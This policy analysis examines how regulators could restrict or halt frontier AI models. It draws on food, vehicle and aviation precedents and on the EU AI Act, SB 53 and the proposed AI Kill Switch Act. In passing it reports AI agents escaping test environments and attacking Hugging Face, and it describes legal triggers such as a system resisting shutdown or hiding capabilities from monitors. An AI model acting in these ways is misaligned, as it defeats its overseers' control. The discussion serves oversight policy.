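### When punishment discourages disclosure

Much of the evidence comes from developers, so a government that punishes them for what they reveal may learn less. If officials had responded to OpenAI's voluntary warning about Astra in August by shutting down the whole company, the next developer might have run an easier test or kept the result to itself.

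Companies already have a reason to keep dangers out of their records. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning that an engineer who emails a supervisor about a possible design flaw may later implicate the company in a lawsuit. They propose requiring companies to document risks and opening those documents to outside scrutiny, so that a company gets into trouble for failing to keep them.

The size of the penalties also affects whether a company reports a flaw. Suppose Larkfield finds the flaw itself. It would pay a $20 million fine if it reported the flaw, and $200 million if officials discovered that it had hidden it. A company that cared only about fines would stay silent whenever the chance of discovery was below 10%. Cutting the fine for a reported flaw to $2 million would lower that threshold to 1%. Whistleblowers and embedded evaluators also discourage silence by raising the chance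 of discovery.

The lighter penalty should reward only the report. Larkfield would still have to block the dangerous use and repair the model on time, and officials could still restrict the model if the danger were urgent. Otherwise, a company could report a flaw, receive the lighter penalty and leave the flaw in place.

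## How do regulators in other industries decide when to step in?

American safety laws often let a regulator act before it has proof of harm, usually after giving the company a chance to address the risk itself. In an emergency, officials can skip that step. But they don't always use these powers. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could have grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after a crash in October 2018. It waited until March 2019, three days after a second crash killed another 157 people.

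### Food and cars

The U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs* lets officials act against a food when there is a "reasonable probability" that it is adulterated or has an undeclared allergen, and that it will cause serious illness or death. They can use information from any source and don't always need a laboratory result. Congress evidently expected some cases without one, because it asked for an annual report on any cases where no test had confirmed the adulteration.

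The FDA, which regulates most food, must first give the company a chance to voluntarily stop distributing the food and recall it. If the company refuses or misses the deadline, the agency can order it to stop selling the food immediately. The agency must then offer an informal hearing within two days of the order. After that, it either withdraws the order, if the grounds for the order were inadequate, or requires a recall with a timetable and progress reports.

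Car regulation takes longer. The U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* covers defects related to motor vehicle safety, which it defines as protection against "unreasonable risk" of accidents and of death or injury in them. If the Transportation Department initially decides that a car has such a defect, it must immediately tell the manufacturer and share the information behind the decision. The manufacturer can then argue that there is no defect or that it does not affect safety. The department must give the manufacturer that chance before making a final decision and ordering it to notify owners and fix the cars.

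The manufacturer can challenge the order in a federal district court. In the meantime, under *49 USC 30121*, the department can make the manufacturer send owners a provisional notice, telling them what the defect is and that the company disputes it. This is useful because people can protect themselves while the dispute continues. If Larkfield called the flaw in its model minor, officials could likewise make the company warn the water plants without publishing the technique.

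Manufacturers also have to report defects, but only if they learn of a defect and decide "in good faith" that it affects safety. A company that sincerely thinks a defect is harmless does not have to report it. The government can overrule that judgment only if it finds the defect some other way.

### Acting before a hearing

"Imminent hazard" powers let officials act before holding a hearing. Under federal drug law, the health secretary can suspend a drug's approval immediately on finding an imminent hazard to public health, and must then offer the company an expedited hearing. Under FDA rules, the danger must be one that should not continue during a hearing, but nobody has to have been hurt yet. A related provision, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, lets officials order companies to immediately stop distributing a controlled substance, such as an opioid, if it would probably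 cause serious harm or death. Officials only have to give the companies an opportunity to consult the agency first.

Aviation law goes further. The head of the FAA can issue an emergency order without notice if, in his opinion, safety requires immediate action.

| Power | Trigger | How certain officials must be | Company's chance to act first | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food recall | Adulteration or an undeclared allergen that will cause serious illness or death | Reasonable probability | Yes, by a deadline officials set | Informal hearing within two days of the order |
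| Vehicle defect order | A defect that creates an unreasonable risk | No fixed level in the statute; officials decide after hearing the manufacturer | Yes, before the final decision | Lawsuit in a federal district court |
| Drug suspension | An imminent hazard to public health | A finding by the health secretary | No | Expedited hearing after the suspension |
| Aviation emergency order | An emergency that requires immediate action | The opinion of the head of the FAA | Not required | Federal appeals court |
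| Suspension of a driverless test permit in California | A practice that makes immediate suspension necessary for safety | A finding by the state's motor vehicle department | No | Hearing on request, with the permit suspended in the meantime |

Regulators do not need more certainty to use emergency powers than ordinary ones, even though the emergency powers are harsher. The main safeguard against acting on weaker evidence is that the company can contest the order afterward. This protects the company only if the hearing comes quickly. A business that has had to stop selling its product is much better off waiting two days for a hearing than two months.

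### The 737 MAX between its two crashes

The 737 MAX had flight-control software called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on one of two sensors that measure the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could repeatedly push the nose down when the plane was flying normally.

The most detailed account of what followed is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation. It is highly critical of both Boeing and the FAA, but it quotes many of their internal documents.

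In 2012, six years before the first crash, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and found the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumed that pilots would react to this kind of fault in four seconds. Boeing mentioned the test in at least six internal documents but told the committee that it could find no record of sharing it with the FAA.

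On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 set off MCAS more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. On November 6, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin telling pilots to use an existing emergency procedure, and the FAA issued a similar order the next day. Neither document named MCAS, which most MAX pilots had never heard of. The FAA had deleted the name from its draft because, it later said, an unfamiliar term might confuse pilots in an emergency. Boeing described the system to airlines on November 10, after many of them had asked for information.

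The FAA later said it had already decided that MCAS needed a redesign. On December 3 it estimated that leaving the software as it was, even with the new instructions to pilots, would lead to more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths over the life of the fleet. The FAA still let the planes fly while Boeing worked on a repair, which the agency expected by July 2019.

By the FAA's figures, that decision was less reckless than the death toll suggests. The estimate of 15 crashes covered 30 years and a future fleet of 4,800 planes, and fewer than 400 were flying at the time. If every plane carried the same risk and an average of 400 flew during the seven months until the repair, the chance of another crash in that time would be about 2%.

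But the estimate assumed that only one pilot in 100 would respond wrongly to MCAS. If the true figure were ten in 100, the chance of another crash would be more than 20%. Boeing's simulator test was direct evidence on this question, but the FAA apparently never received it. The agency could also have put ordinary airline crews in a simulator and set off all the alarms that the Lion Air pilots had faced. It did have one partly reassuring example. The day before the crash, a different crew had met the same fault on the same plane and landed safely, but only because a third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, told them what to do.

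The repair was also late. A Boeing official told the American Airlines pilots' union in late November that it might take about six weeks, but it was still unfinished in January. That month, Boeing proposed that pilots need only read material about MCAS. In the five months after the crash, Boeing delivered nearly 150 more MAX planes, which brought the fleet to 387. A draft FAA review in February found that Boeing had broken no rules.

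Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on March 10, 2019, after a sensor failed and MCAS again pushed the nose down. By March 12, China, Britain, Australia and several other countries had grounded the Boeing 737 MAX. That evening, the FAA said its review gave "no basis to order grounding the aircraft". The next morning, Boeing showed officials that the two crashed planes had followed similar flight paths, and told them that a part found at the crash site showed the wing flaps in the position that allows MCAS to operate. The FAA grounded the MAX that day, according to its *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2022).

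### What the delay shows

Much of the criticism concerns the three days after the second crash. AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max* reports that a later Transportation Department review found that the FAA had waited to obtain and interpret more detailed data, and that managers had not overruled staff who wanted to ground the plane.

The four and a half months between the crashes are a clearer case of an unaddressed risk. Boeing and the FAA both knew about the flaw and had accepted that the software had to change. In the meantime they relied on a temporary measure, as Larkfield does when it schedules a repair for its next model, but nobody had shown that the measure worked.

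The FAA can point to uncertainty about the full cause of the first crash in its defense, but that was a weak reason to trust the temporary measure, because the agency had no better evidence that pilots could handle the fault. A hearing memo from the U.S. House of Representatives (2019) notes that Indonesia's preliminary report on the crash contained no analysis and that investigators had not yet recovered the cockpit voice recorder. The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight* reports that the department's inspector general found FAA engineers did not fully understand MCAS until after that crash.

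An emergency order legally required only the opinion of the head of the FAA, but the agency set itself a higher standard by looking for data showing that the plane was unsafe. Once there had been a fatal crash and the design flaw was known, it would have done better to ask Boeing for data showing that the plane was safe enough to fly until the flaw was fixed.

If the FAA had set a deadline based on Boeing's six-week estimate for a fix, the 737 MAX would have stopped flying in early January, two months before the second crash. Boeing could have kept the planes flying only by showing that pilots reliably coped with the fault.

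The case also shows that following the rules does not make a product safe. After the first crash, Boeing and the FAA each reviewed the development of MCAS and found no violation. An AI developer could similarly comply fully with its safety framework and still leave a serious risk in place.

### What Cruise told California

On the night of October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian, who fell into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The car braked hard and stopped, then moved about another 20 feet while attempting to pull over, with the pedestrian still underneath.

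Cruise met state officials the next day. According to the suspension order from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV, 2023), officials saw a video that ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise did not mention that the car had moved again. Officials learned of the second movement from another agency and received the full video on October 13. According to *Cruise Shuts Down Self-Driving Cars Due to California Safety Concerns*, Cruise said it had shared the material proactively and swiftly. The department's account is more specific, but it comes from one side of the dispute.

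On October 24, 2023, the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits to operate and test cars without a driver. The department's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists four legal grounds, including that the cars were unsafe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the order, Cruise's omission mattered for safety as well as honesty because it hindered officials from quickly judging whether the cars were safe.

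The department acted on a single accident that another driver had started, without estimating how often Cruise's cars would make the same mistake. That was reasonable, because every car running the same software could fail the same way. The department also kept the restriction narrow by letting Cruise continue testing with a safety driver, which gave the company a way to work on the problem. To get its other permits back, Cruise had to show it had corrected the deficiencies. It could ask for a hearing on its driverless test permit within 60 days, but the suspension would stay in force.

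California could suspend Cruise's autonomous vehicles quickly because the company needed a permit. *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) says that a second state agency, the Public Utilities Commission, had overlapping authority. San Francisco had earlier asked the commission to set safety requirements before allowing driverless cars to expand in the city.

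### What carries over to frontier AI

The food recall procedure would suit many disputes over a model that runs on the developer's own servers. Officials would describe the flaw, set a short deadline and, if the company missed it, restrict the dangerous use and hold a hearing within two days. On that schedule, the Commerce Department would have had to defend its June 2026 order against Anthropic by June 14, more than two weeks before it withdrew the controls.

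The 737 MAX case suggests how officials should treat temporary safeguards. If Larkfield adds a filter while it retrains its model, the filter has to contain the problem until the retraining is done, as the FAA expected pilots to do until the plane was repaired. Before officials agree to wait, they should have independent testers try to get around the filter, and they should set an end date for the agreement.

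California's treatment of Cruise is also a good precedent, perhaps more so for AI than for cars, because bystanders can see what a driverless car does on a public street, while outsiders may never see what a model does inside the company. If a developer leaves a failed test out of its report, officials have reason to doubt the rest of the report and to restrict the model until they can check it. They should still distinguish concealment from misunderstanding, since OpenAI's staff apparently did not understand what their agents' messages meant before the attack on Hugging Face.

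Recalls are harder to copy because they apply to a particular food product or particular cars. A developer can change a model every few weeks, and customers can build it into thousands of other products. An order against "Fable 5" might miss a slightly altered version with the same flaw, while an order against everything based on it could shut down harmless services. Officials would do better to define the defect by what the model does, such as producing working attack code for a certain kind of industrial plant, and apply the order to any version that does it.

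Accident statistics are also scarce for AI. In a 1975 case about General Motors wheels, a federal appeals court held that the government could prove a defect by showing a significant number of failures, meaning more than a trivial number. Regulators can count wheel failures, but nobody has comparable records of attacks carried out with a model's help. Testers can partly make up for this by repeating the same request hundreds of times to see how often the model fails, but this doesn't show how many attackers will exploit the flaw. The FAA had decades of accident data and still made an assumption about pilots that probably understated the danger, so officials should trust early estimates of AI risk even less.

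Food regulators can also rely on an established testing system. When a company tests food because of a suspected safety problem, federal law generally requires a government or accredited laboratory to do the testing and send the results directly to the FDA. AI has no equivalent accreditation, and METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its results on GPT-5.6 Sol. Lawmakers could require direct reporting of AI test results now, before experts agree on the tests.

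The biggest difference with AI is how easily a model can spread. The FAA knew how many MAX planes existed and which airlines flew them, and a food company can usually trace the shops it supplied. Nobody can trace every copy of an open-weight model, so neither a recall nor a grounding would work.

For open-weight models, the closest parallel is the approval that a new aircraft needs before it carries passengers. The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX before the agency's engineers fully understood MCAS, part of the plane's flight-control software. A similar check on a model's weights would need testers with full access to the model and to the developer's records of its failures.

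## What can regulators order under the laws now in force?

The European Union has the most complete set of legal powers designed for frontier models. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand a developer's records, test the model itself, and order the developer to fix the model or take it off the European market. It can fine a company that refuses. By early December 2026, the Commission had publicly confirmed using only its power to demand records. California's SB 53, which New York and Illinois have followed, mainly makes developers publish and report, and it gives no official the power to halt a model. Britain has no law on frontier models. Chinese authorities can suspend AI services open to the public.

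### Which models the EU Act covers

The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The definition, reproduced in AI Act Documents' *Article 55*, covers dangers that come from the most capable models and can spread widely, including foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This is much broader than California's definition of catastrophic risk because it has no minimum number of victims and includes harm to rights.

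Under Article 51, as the European Commission publishes it, a model is presumed to fall into this class if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. If Larkfield used 2 × 10<sup>26</sup>, that would be 20 times the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model that used less computing power if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. This matters for models that developers make cheaply by distilling larger ones.

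Article 55 gives the developer of such a model four duties:

- test the model with up-to-date methods, including attempts to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, release and use
- record serious incidents and possible remedies, and report them "without undue delay"
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack

The article does not specify how many days a developer has to report an incident, so a developer has more room to argue about timing than it would under California's 15-day rule. But the second duty goes further than anything in SB 53, because Larkfield would have to reduce the risk as well as describe it, regardless of what its own safety framework required.

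Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signers. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. Meta has the same legal duties but must find another way to convince the Commission that it meets them.

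### From suspicion to withdrawal

Suppose the researcher who found Larkfield's flaw takes her transcripts to the Act's scientific panel. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* describes the panel as 60 independent experts who support enforcement. Under Article 90 in the European Commission's text, the panel can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level. The panel has to give the facts and its reasons but does not have to prove the danger, so her transcripts might well be enough for an alert.

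The Commission does not have to act on an alert and can act without one. Since August it has also run a complaints tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build products on other developers' models. A security firm that uses Larkfield's model could therefore report the flaw directly.

The Commission would probably start with a request for information. Article 91, also in the European Commission's text, requires the request to state its legal basis and purpose, what the company must supply and by when, and the fines for a false or incomplete answer. Larkfield would have to supply the records, including any showing when its engineers repeated the researcher's steps. The Commission may ask for anything it needs to judge whether a company is complying, so it need not suspect a particular flaw first.

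*Article 92* lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a model if the records don't settle whether the developer complied, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk. The office must first consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit. It can then request access through the model's ordinary programming interface or deeper access, including to the source code, and it can appoint independent experts to run the tests. In Larkfield's case, the interface would be enough to repeat the researcher's conversations, but testing how the model behaves after someone retrains it to stop refusing would require deeper access.

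Experts appointed under Article 92 work for the Commission, unlike METR when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer that denies these experts access risks a fine.

The strongest measures are in the European Commission's *Article 93*. "Where necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request a developer to:

1. comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as technical documentation, copyright and appointing a representative in the EU
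2. reduce a risk, if an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level"
3. restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it

The phrase "serious and substantiated concern" requires officials to have evidence, but not to find that harm is likely. If an independent expert ran Larkfield's code successfully on software that plants use, that would presumably be enough, even if nobody could say how likely an attack was. The concern must also come from an evaluation, so the Commission could not use the researcher's transcripts alone to demand a repair under this clause, however convincing they were.

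Oddly, the article attaches this standard to the second measure but not to the third. Read literally, it requires an evaluation before the Commission can ask for a filter, but lets the Commission ask a developer to withdraw the whole model whenever that is "necessary and appropriate". A developer would almost certainly argue in court that the harsher measure needs at least as much evidence. The Commission would therefore be wise to complete an evaluation first when it has time.

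The first measure has a gap too, because it does not cover Article 55. If Larkfield never tested its model for cyber risks, the Commission could not use this measure to make it start, and would have to rely on an evaluation or a fine.

Before asking for any of these measures, the AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If Larkfield offered to block the topic within a week and finish retraining by September, the Commission could make the offer legally binding and declare that it had no further grounds for action. This would work well when a developer has postponed a repair, because its target date would become an obligation. But the 737 MAX would give the Commission good reason to have the filter tested before closing the case.

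### Fines, speed and reach

Article 93 uses the word "request", but the European Commission can fine a developer that ignores one. Under *Article 101*, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the maximum for developers with turnover above €500 million. The Commission must find that the developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently. If managers carelessly failed to look for a danger, the Commission need not prove that they knew of it. It must also share its preliminary findings and let the company respond. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

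If Larkfield had a turnover of €5 billion, its maximum fine would be €150 million, far less than the $2 billion in sales it stood to lose by waiting. A company that thought only about money might therefore pay the fine and keep selling. Article 101 refers to calculating periodic penalty payments but sets no daily rate, unlike the proposed FRONTIER Act, which sets one of $10 million. The threat would be stronger if the Commission could fine a company again for continuing to refuse.

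The procedure could also be slow. The Act sets no overall timetable, and the Commission chooses the deadline for each request. Detailed rules for the procedure took effect on August 10, 2026. According to AI Act Documents' *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, they cover how developers must give access, how the Commission picks experts, and how a company can see the file and respond to the findings against it.

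Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* reports that a draft of those rules would let the Commission order urgent interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, if there was a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act protects. The Commission would need only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence looked sufficient before a full investigation. In ordinary proceedings, companies would have at least 14 days to comment on preliminary findings. Interim measures would be most useful just before a developer published a model's weights, when even 14 days could be too long. But they would require an apparent breach of the Act, so they would not help against a dangerous model whose developer had followed every rule.

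Withdrawing a model from the EU market also gives Europeans limited protection. If Larkfield stopped serving European customers, an attacker in another country could still use its model to write code to attack a European water plant. A repair would protect Europeans better, because Larkfield would probably apply it everywhere.

### Models still under test

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. That exclusion could matter a great deal for the break-in at Hugging Face, which was carried out mostly by an unreleased research model.

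A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission will not apply the rules during testing. The official added that the Act does apply if a model escapes from its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Some legal experts think the Act covers only models already on sale. The official's reading makes practical sense, but it is hard to find in the definition, which depends on what a model is used for and whether it has reached the market. Under that reading, the law would also apply only after an escape, although the duties to test and contain the model would have been most useful before it.

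The Commission has two better arguments. First, it could argue that GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack, and that OpenAI had released that model more widely on July 9, two days before the break-in began. Second, it could argue that Article 55 requires developers to deal with systemic risks that stem from a model's development, a duty that would mean little if everything before release were exempt. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who say officials could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

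According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the rules can cover a model that a company uses only internally if that use is essential to providing a product or service to others, or if it affects the rights of people in the Union. Larkfield could not avoid the Act by keeping its best model in-house and selling reports that the model wrote. A model that staff used only to train its successor might still fall outside the rules.

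OpenAI could also argue that it should not be fined for what it did in July, because the Commission could not enforce the developers' duties until August 2, 2026, after the attack, even though those duties began in August 2025. That argument would not apply to a false or incomplete answer to a request made after enforcement began.

### What the Commission has done since August

Officials quoted in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told the Commission about their incidents before making them public. The first formal requests followed on August 24, three weeks after the powers took effect. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, they were titled "Simple request for information", and developers of models with systemic risk received extra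 questions about Article 55. Borak (2026) reported the requests on August 26 in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, so the August 29 date given in Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* is too late.

More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. Mondaq describes one set of requests about safety, outside testing and the monitoring of models on the market, and another about copyright and training data. Many of the recipients were therefore not suspected of selling a dangerous model. dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed in October that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies.

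Virkkunen has said that the Act requires developers to use outside experts to test very capable models. Article 55 does not mention outside experts, and the detailed expectation comes from the code of practice. The Commission can hold OpenAI and Anthropic to that expectation more easily than Meta, which never signed the code.

On November 6, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the Commission had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which occurred in Europe and which models had caused them. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that the Commission also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices and about reports that new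 models were becoming harder to monitor.

Virkkunen also said that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. If she is right, asking companies more questions will not be enough, because a company cannot report an escape it has not noticed. The Commission should next evaluate the models and the monitoring around them, which Article 92 allows.

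The Commission may soon open formal proceedings against both companies. Bloomberg's sources expected it to do so within weeks, or in January if the decision slipped. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Such requests do not mean that the Commission has found a breach or opened a case, although Punto Informatico had already called this an investigation.

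Critics want the Commission to move faster. Chloé Touzet of the research group SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years. A letter that Uuk summarizes, supported by several civil-society groups and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, among others, asks the EU to use the full range of measures, up to fines and removal from the market, and to build the capacity to check developers' claims about computing power and test results. The Commission's decision to start with questions was reasonable, as Ayres and Braithwaite would advise, but four months later it had not publicly gone further.

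A developer may doubt that the Commission would order it to withdraw a leading American model, even though the Act permits it. One reason may be staffing. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, only 40 people in the office worked on AI safety before its enforcement powers began. Another reason may be politics. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with serious consequences.

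### California's law after a year

SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the European threshold. The heaviest duties, including the published safety framework and the summaries of risk from internal use, apply only to companies that also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. A well-funded laboratory with few customers could therefore build a very capable model and have only the lighter duties, such as reporting incidents and publishing basic information when it releases a model.

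SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. Developers must assess such risks, but the law does not let officials order a halt when a model poses one. If Larkfield told the state that its model could poison a city's water and that it planned to keep selling the model, officials could not use SB 53 to stop the sales.

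Under SB 53, California can penalize a company for failing to publish or report required information, making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, or breaking its own framework. Only the attorney general can bring a case, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. For a company with 500 million in revenue, the European maximum is about 15 times higher. If Larkfield's framework promised to block dangerous code within a week of confirming it, missing that deadline could lead to a penalty, but if the framework didn't mention repairs, the same delay might not violate SB 53.

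Older laws partly fill this gap. California's November suit against OpenAI relies on unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, which could apply to conduct that SB 53 does not mention. But enforcing them depends on a court, which may take months or years to decide.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* is fairly favorable toward SB 53's approach, which Singer and colleagues describe as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government ways to verify their claims. They regard the law as a first step and write that California still needs to build a stronger system for testing and assessing models, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Early choices about how detailed frameworks must be and which incident reports officials should look at first could shape the law's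 results for years.

The report was written by people who know the subject well, some of whom have since joined organizations with a stake in it. One now works for the California office that receives the incident reports, another works for Anthropic, and an adviser has moved to OpenAI. The report's main criticism is still convincing. A law that depends on verification is weak if the state has few people who can verify anything.

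Two California bills from 2025 sought to expand the capacity to assess AI outside government. As introduced, SB 813 would have the attorney general approve private organizations to certify AI models, and certification would give developers some protection in lawsuits over injuries or damage. The danger is that certifiers might compete for customers by setting weaker requirements. AB 1405 would create a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. This would help customers and officials identify unreliable auditors, but it would not require developers to hire an auditor.

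SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have been much stronger. It would have required developers to be able to shut a covered model down completely. It would also have barred them from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The attorney general could have asked a court to order a stop to a violation.

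### New York and Illinois

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited a developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that removed this ban. The amended law follows SB 53 closely and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

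The final version is stricter than California's in some ways. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and they face a penalty of up to $3 million for a repeat violation. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the law. But without the ban, New York can punish Larkfield for hiding a model's danger but not for releasing the model after disclosing that danger.

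Illinois's SB 315 also builds on California's SB 53 and adds independent audits. These address a weakness in the California law, because an auditor could check whether Larkfield had run the tests it promised and whether anyone had acted on the results. The audit would be less useful if Larkfield's framework was poor, since the company could promise only crude tests, run them as described and pass.

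### Britain and China

Britain has no frontier AI law, although its AI Security Institute is one of the best public testing bodies in the world. It tests models with the developers' agreement, but cannot compel a company to hand over a model, repair a flaw the institute finds or delay a release. Other British regulators can act in their own fields, for example if a model misuses personal data, but none has general authority over the safety of frontier models. If Larkfield refused to cooperate, the institute could test the public version as any customer could, then publish its findings.

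China regulates AI mainly as a service to the public. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, providers whose services could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register their algorithms. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop producing it, correct the model and report to the authorities. Officials can order a provider to correct a violation, and can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the violation is serious. They can also have foreign services blocked. These powers depend on a breach of Chinese law rather than a measured level of danger, and much of the content they target is political. The measures do not apply to models that a company develops without offering them to the public in China, so they would not cover a model that escaped during internal testing. Suspending a service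 also cannot recall weights that a Chinese developer has already published.

No US federal statute in force gives officials comparable powers designed for frontier models, so the Commerce Department used export controls in June.

| Law | Can it make a developer disclose? | Can it make a developer fix a model? | Can it stop a model? | On what finding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, including access for testing | Yes, by a request backed by fines or by binding commitments | Yes, by withdrawal from the EU market, again backed by fines | Disclosure: needed to check compliance. Fix: "serious and substantiated concern" after an evaluation. Withdrawal: "necessary and appropriate" |
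| California SB 53 | Yes | Only indirectly, if the developer's own framework promises a repair | No | A missed report, a false statement or a broken framework |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Yes | Only indirectly, as in California | No, since the ban on unreasonably risky releases was dropped | A breach of the reporting and framework duties |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, with independent audits | An audit can expose a fault but is not an order to repair it | An audit cannot halt a model | A failure to meet the law's duties |
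| United Kingdom | No frontier AI law; testing is voluntary | No general power | No general power | None |
| China's generative AI measures | Yes, for public services | Yes | Yes, by suspending the service | A violation of the rules; for suspension, a refusal to correct it or a serious case |

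## What new powers to stop a model are proposed, and how would they have worked in 2026?

American lawmakers are considering several ways to let the government stop a frontier model. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after an incident. A draft bill from Anthropic would require the Commerce Department to first persuade a judge that a catastrophe was imminent. Neither was law by early December 2026, and on the public evidence, neither would have supported the June order against Fable 5. The AI Kill Switch Act might have covered the attack on Hugging Face, depending on whether an agent that escapes from a test still counts as part of the test.

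### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI publicly admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack. The bill would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their systems and would let the government order them to do so.

The text before the U.S. House covers a company that offers others access to an AI system and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Developing the system must also have taken more than $100 million of computing power, at market prices for cloud computing. A software company that builds its product on someone else's model could also meet this definition. The Secretary would update the definitions every year.

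The Secretary could issue an order after determining that one of four things had happened outside red-teaming "or other structured testing":

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend, and that killed at least 10 people or did at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from the mechanisms that monitor it or can shut it down
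- a loss of control, meaning that the system pursued a goal its developer or operator did not intend

Those harm figures are unusually low. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the American bills it compared set the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 to 100 deaths and more than $1 billion in damage.

No clause requires the government to wait for the developer's own controls to fail. Interference with a shutdown and concealment from monitoring are themselves failures of control, but the harm trigger doesn't depend on such a failure. If a model's unintended conduct killed ten people, the Secretary could issue an order even if the company was already repairing the model. The company's response would matter mainly when the Secretary chose a measure, because the order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. A company that had already contained the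 danger could argue for a mild measure.

The bill would also let the government give orders only after an incident "has occurred". In *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), an announcement from Ted Lieu's office, Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation praised the bill for letting officials act when a system poses a "credible risk". But the bill uses that phrase in a list of capabilities that the Secretary must consider requiring companies to maintain, such as slowing a system down, disabling one of its abilities or suspending it.

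The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The bill sets no standard of proof for the determination and no expiry date for orders. A company under an order would have to preserve the model's weights and its operating records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then verify compliance, inspecting the site if necessary, and report their reasons to Congress.

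The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would be denied automatically. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of its being issued. Fines for defying an order could reach $20 million a day, twice the maximum under the FRONTIER Act. At that rate, Larkfield's fines would take 100 days to equal the $2 billion in sales it feared losing by waiting.

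One gap in the bill is that it might not cover a developer that only publishes its model's weights. The bill applies to companies that provide access through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar.

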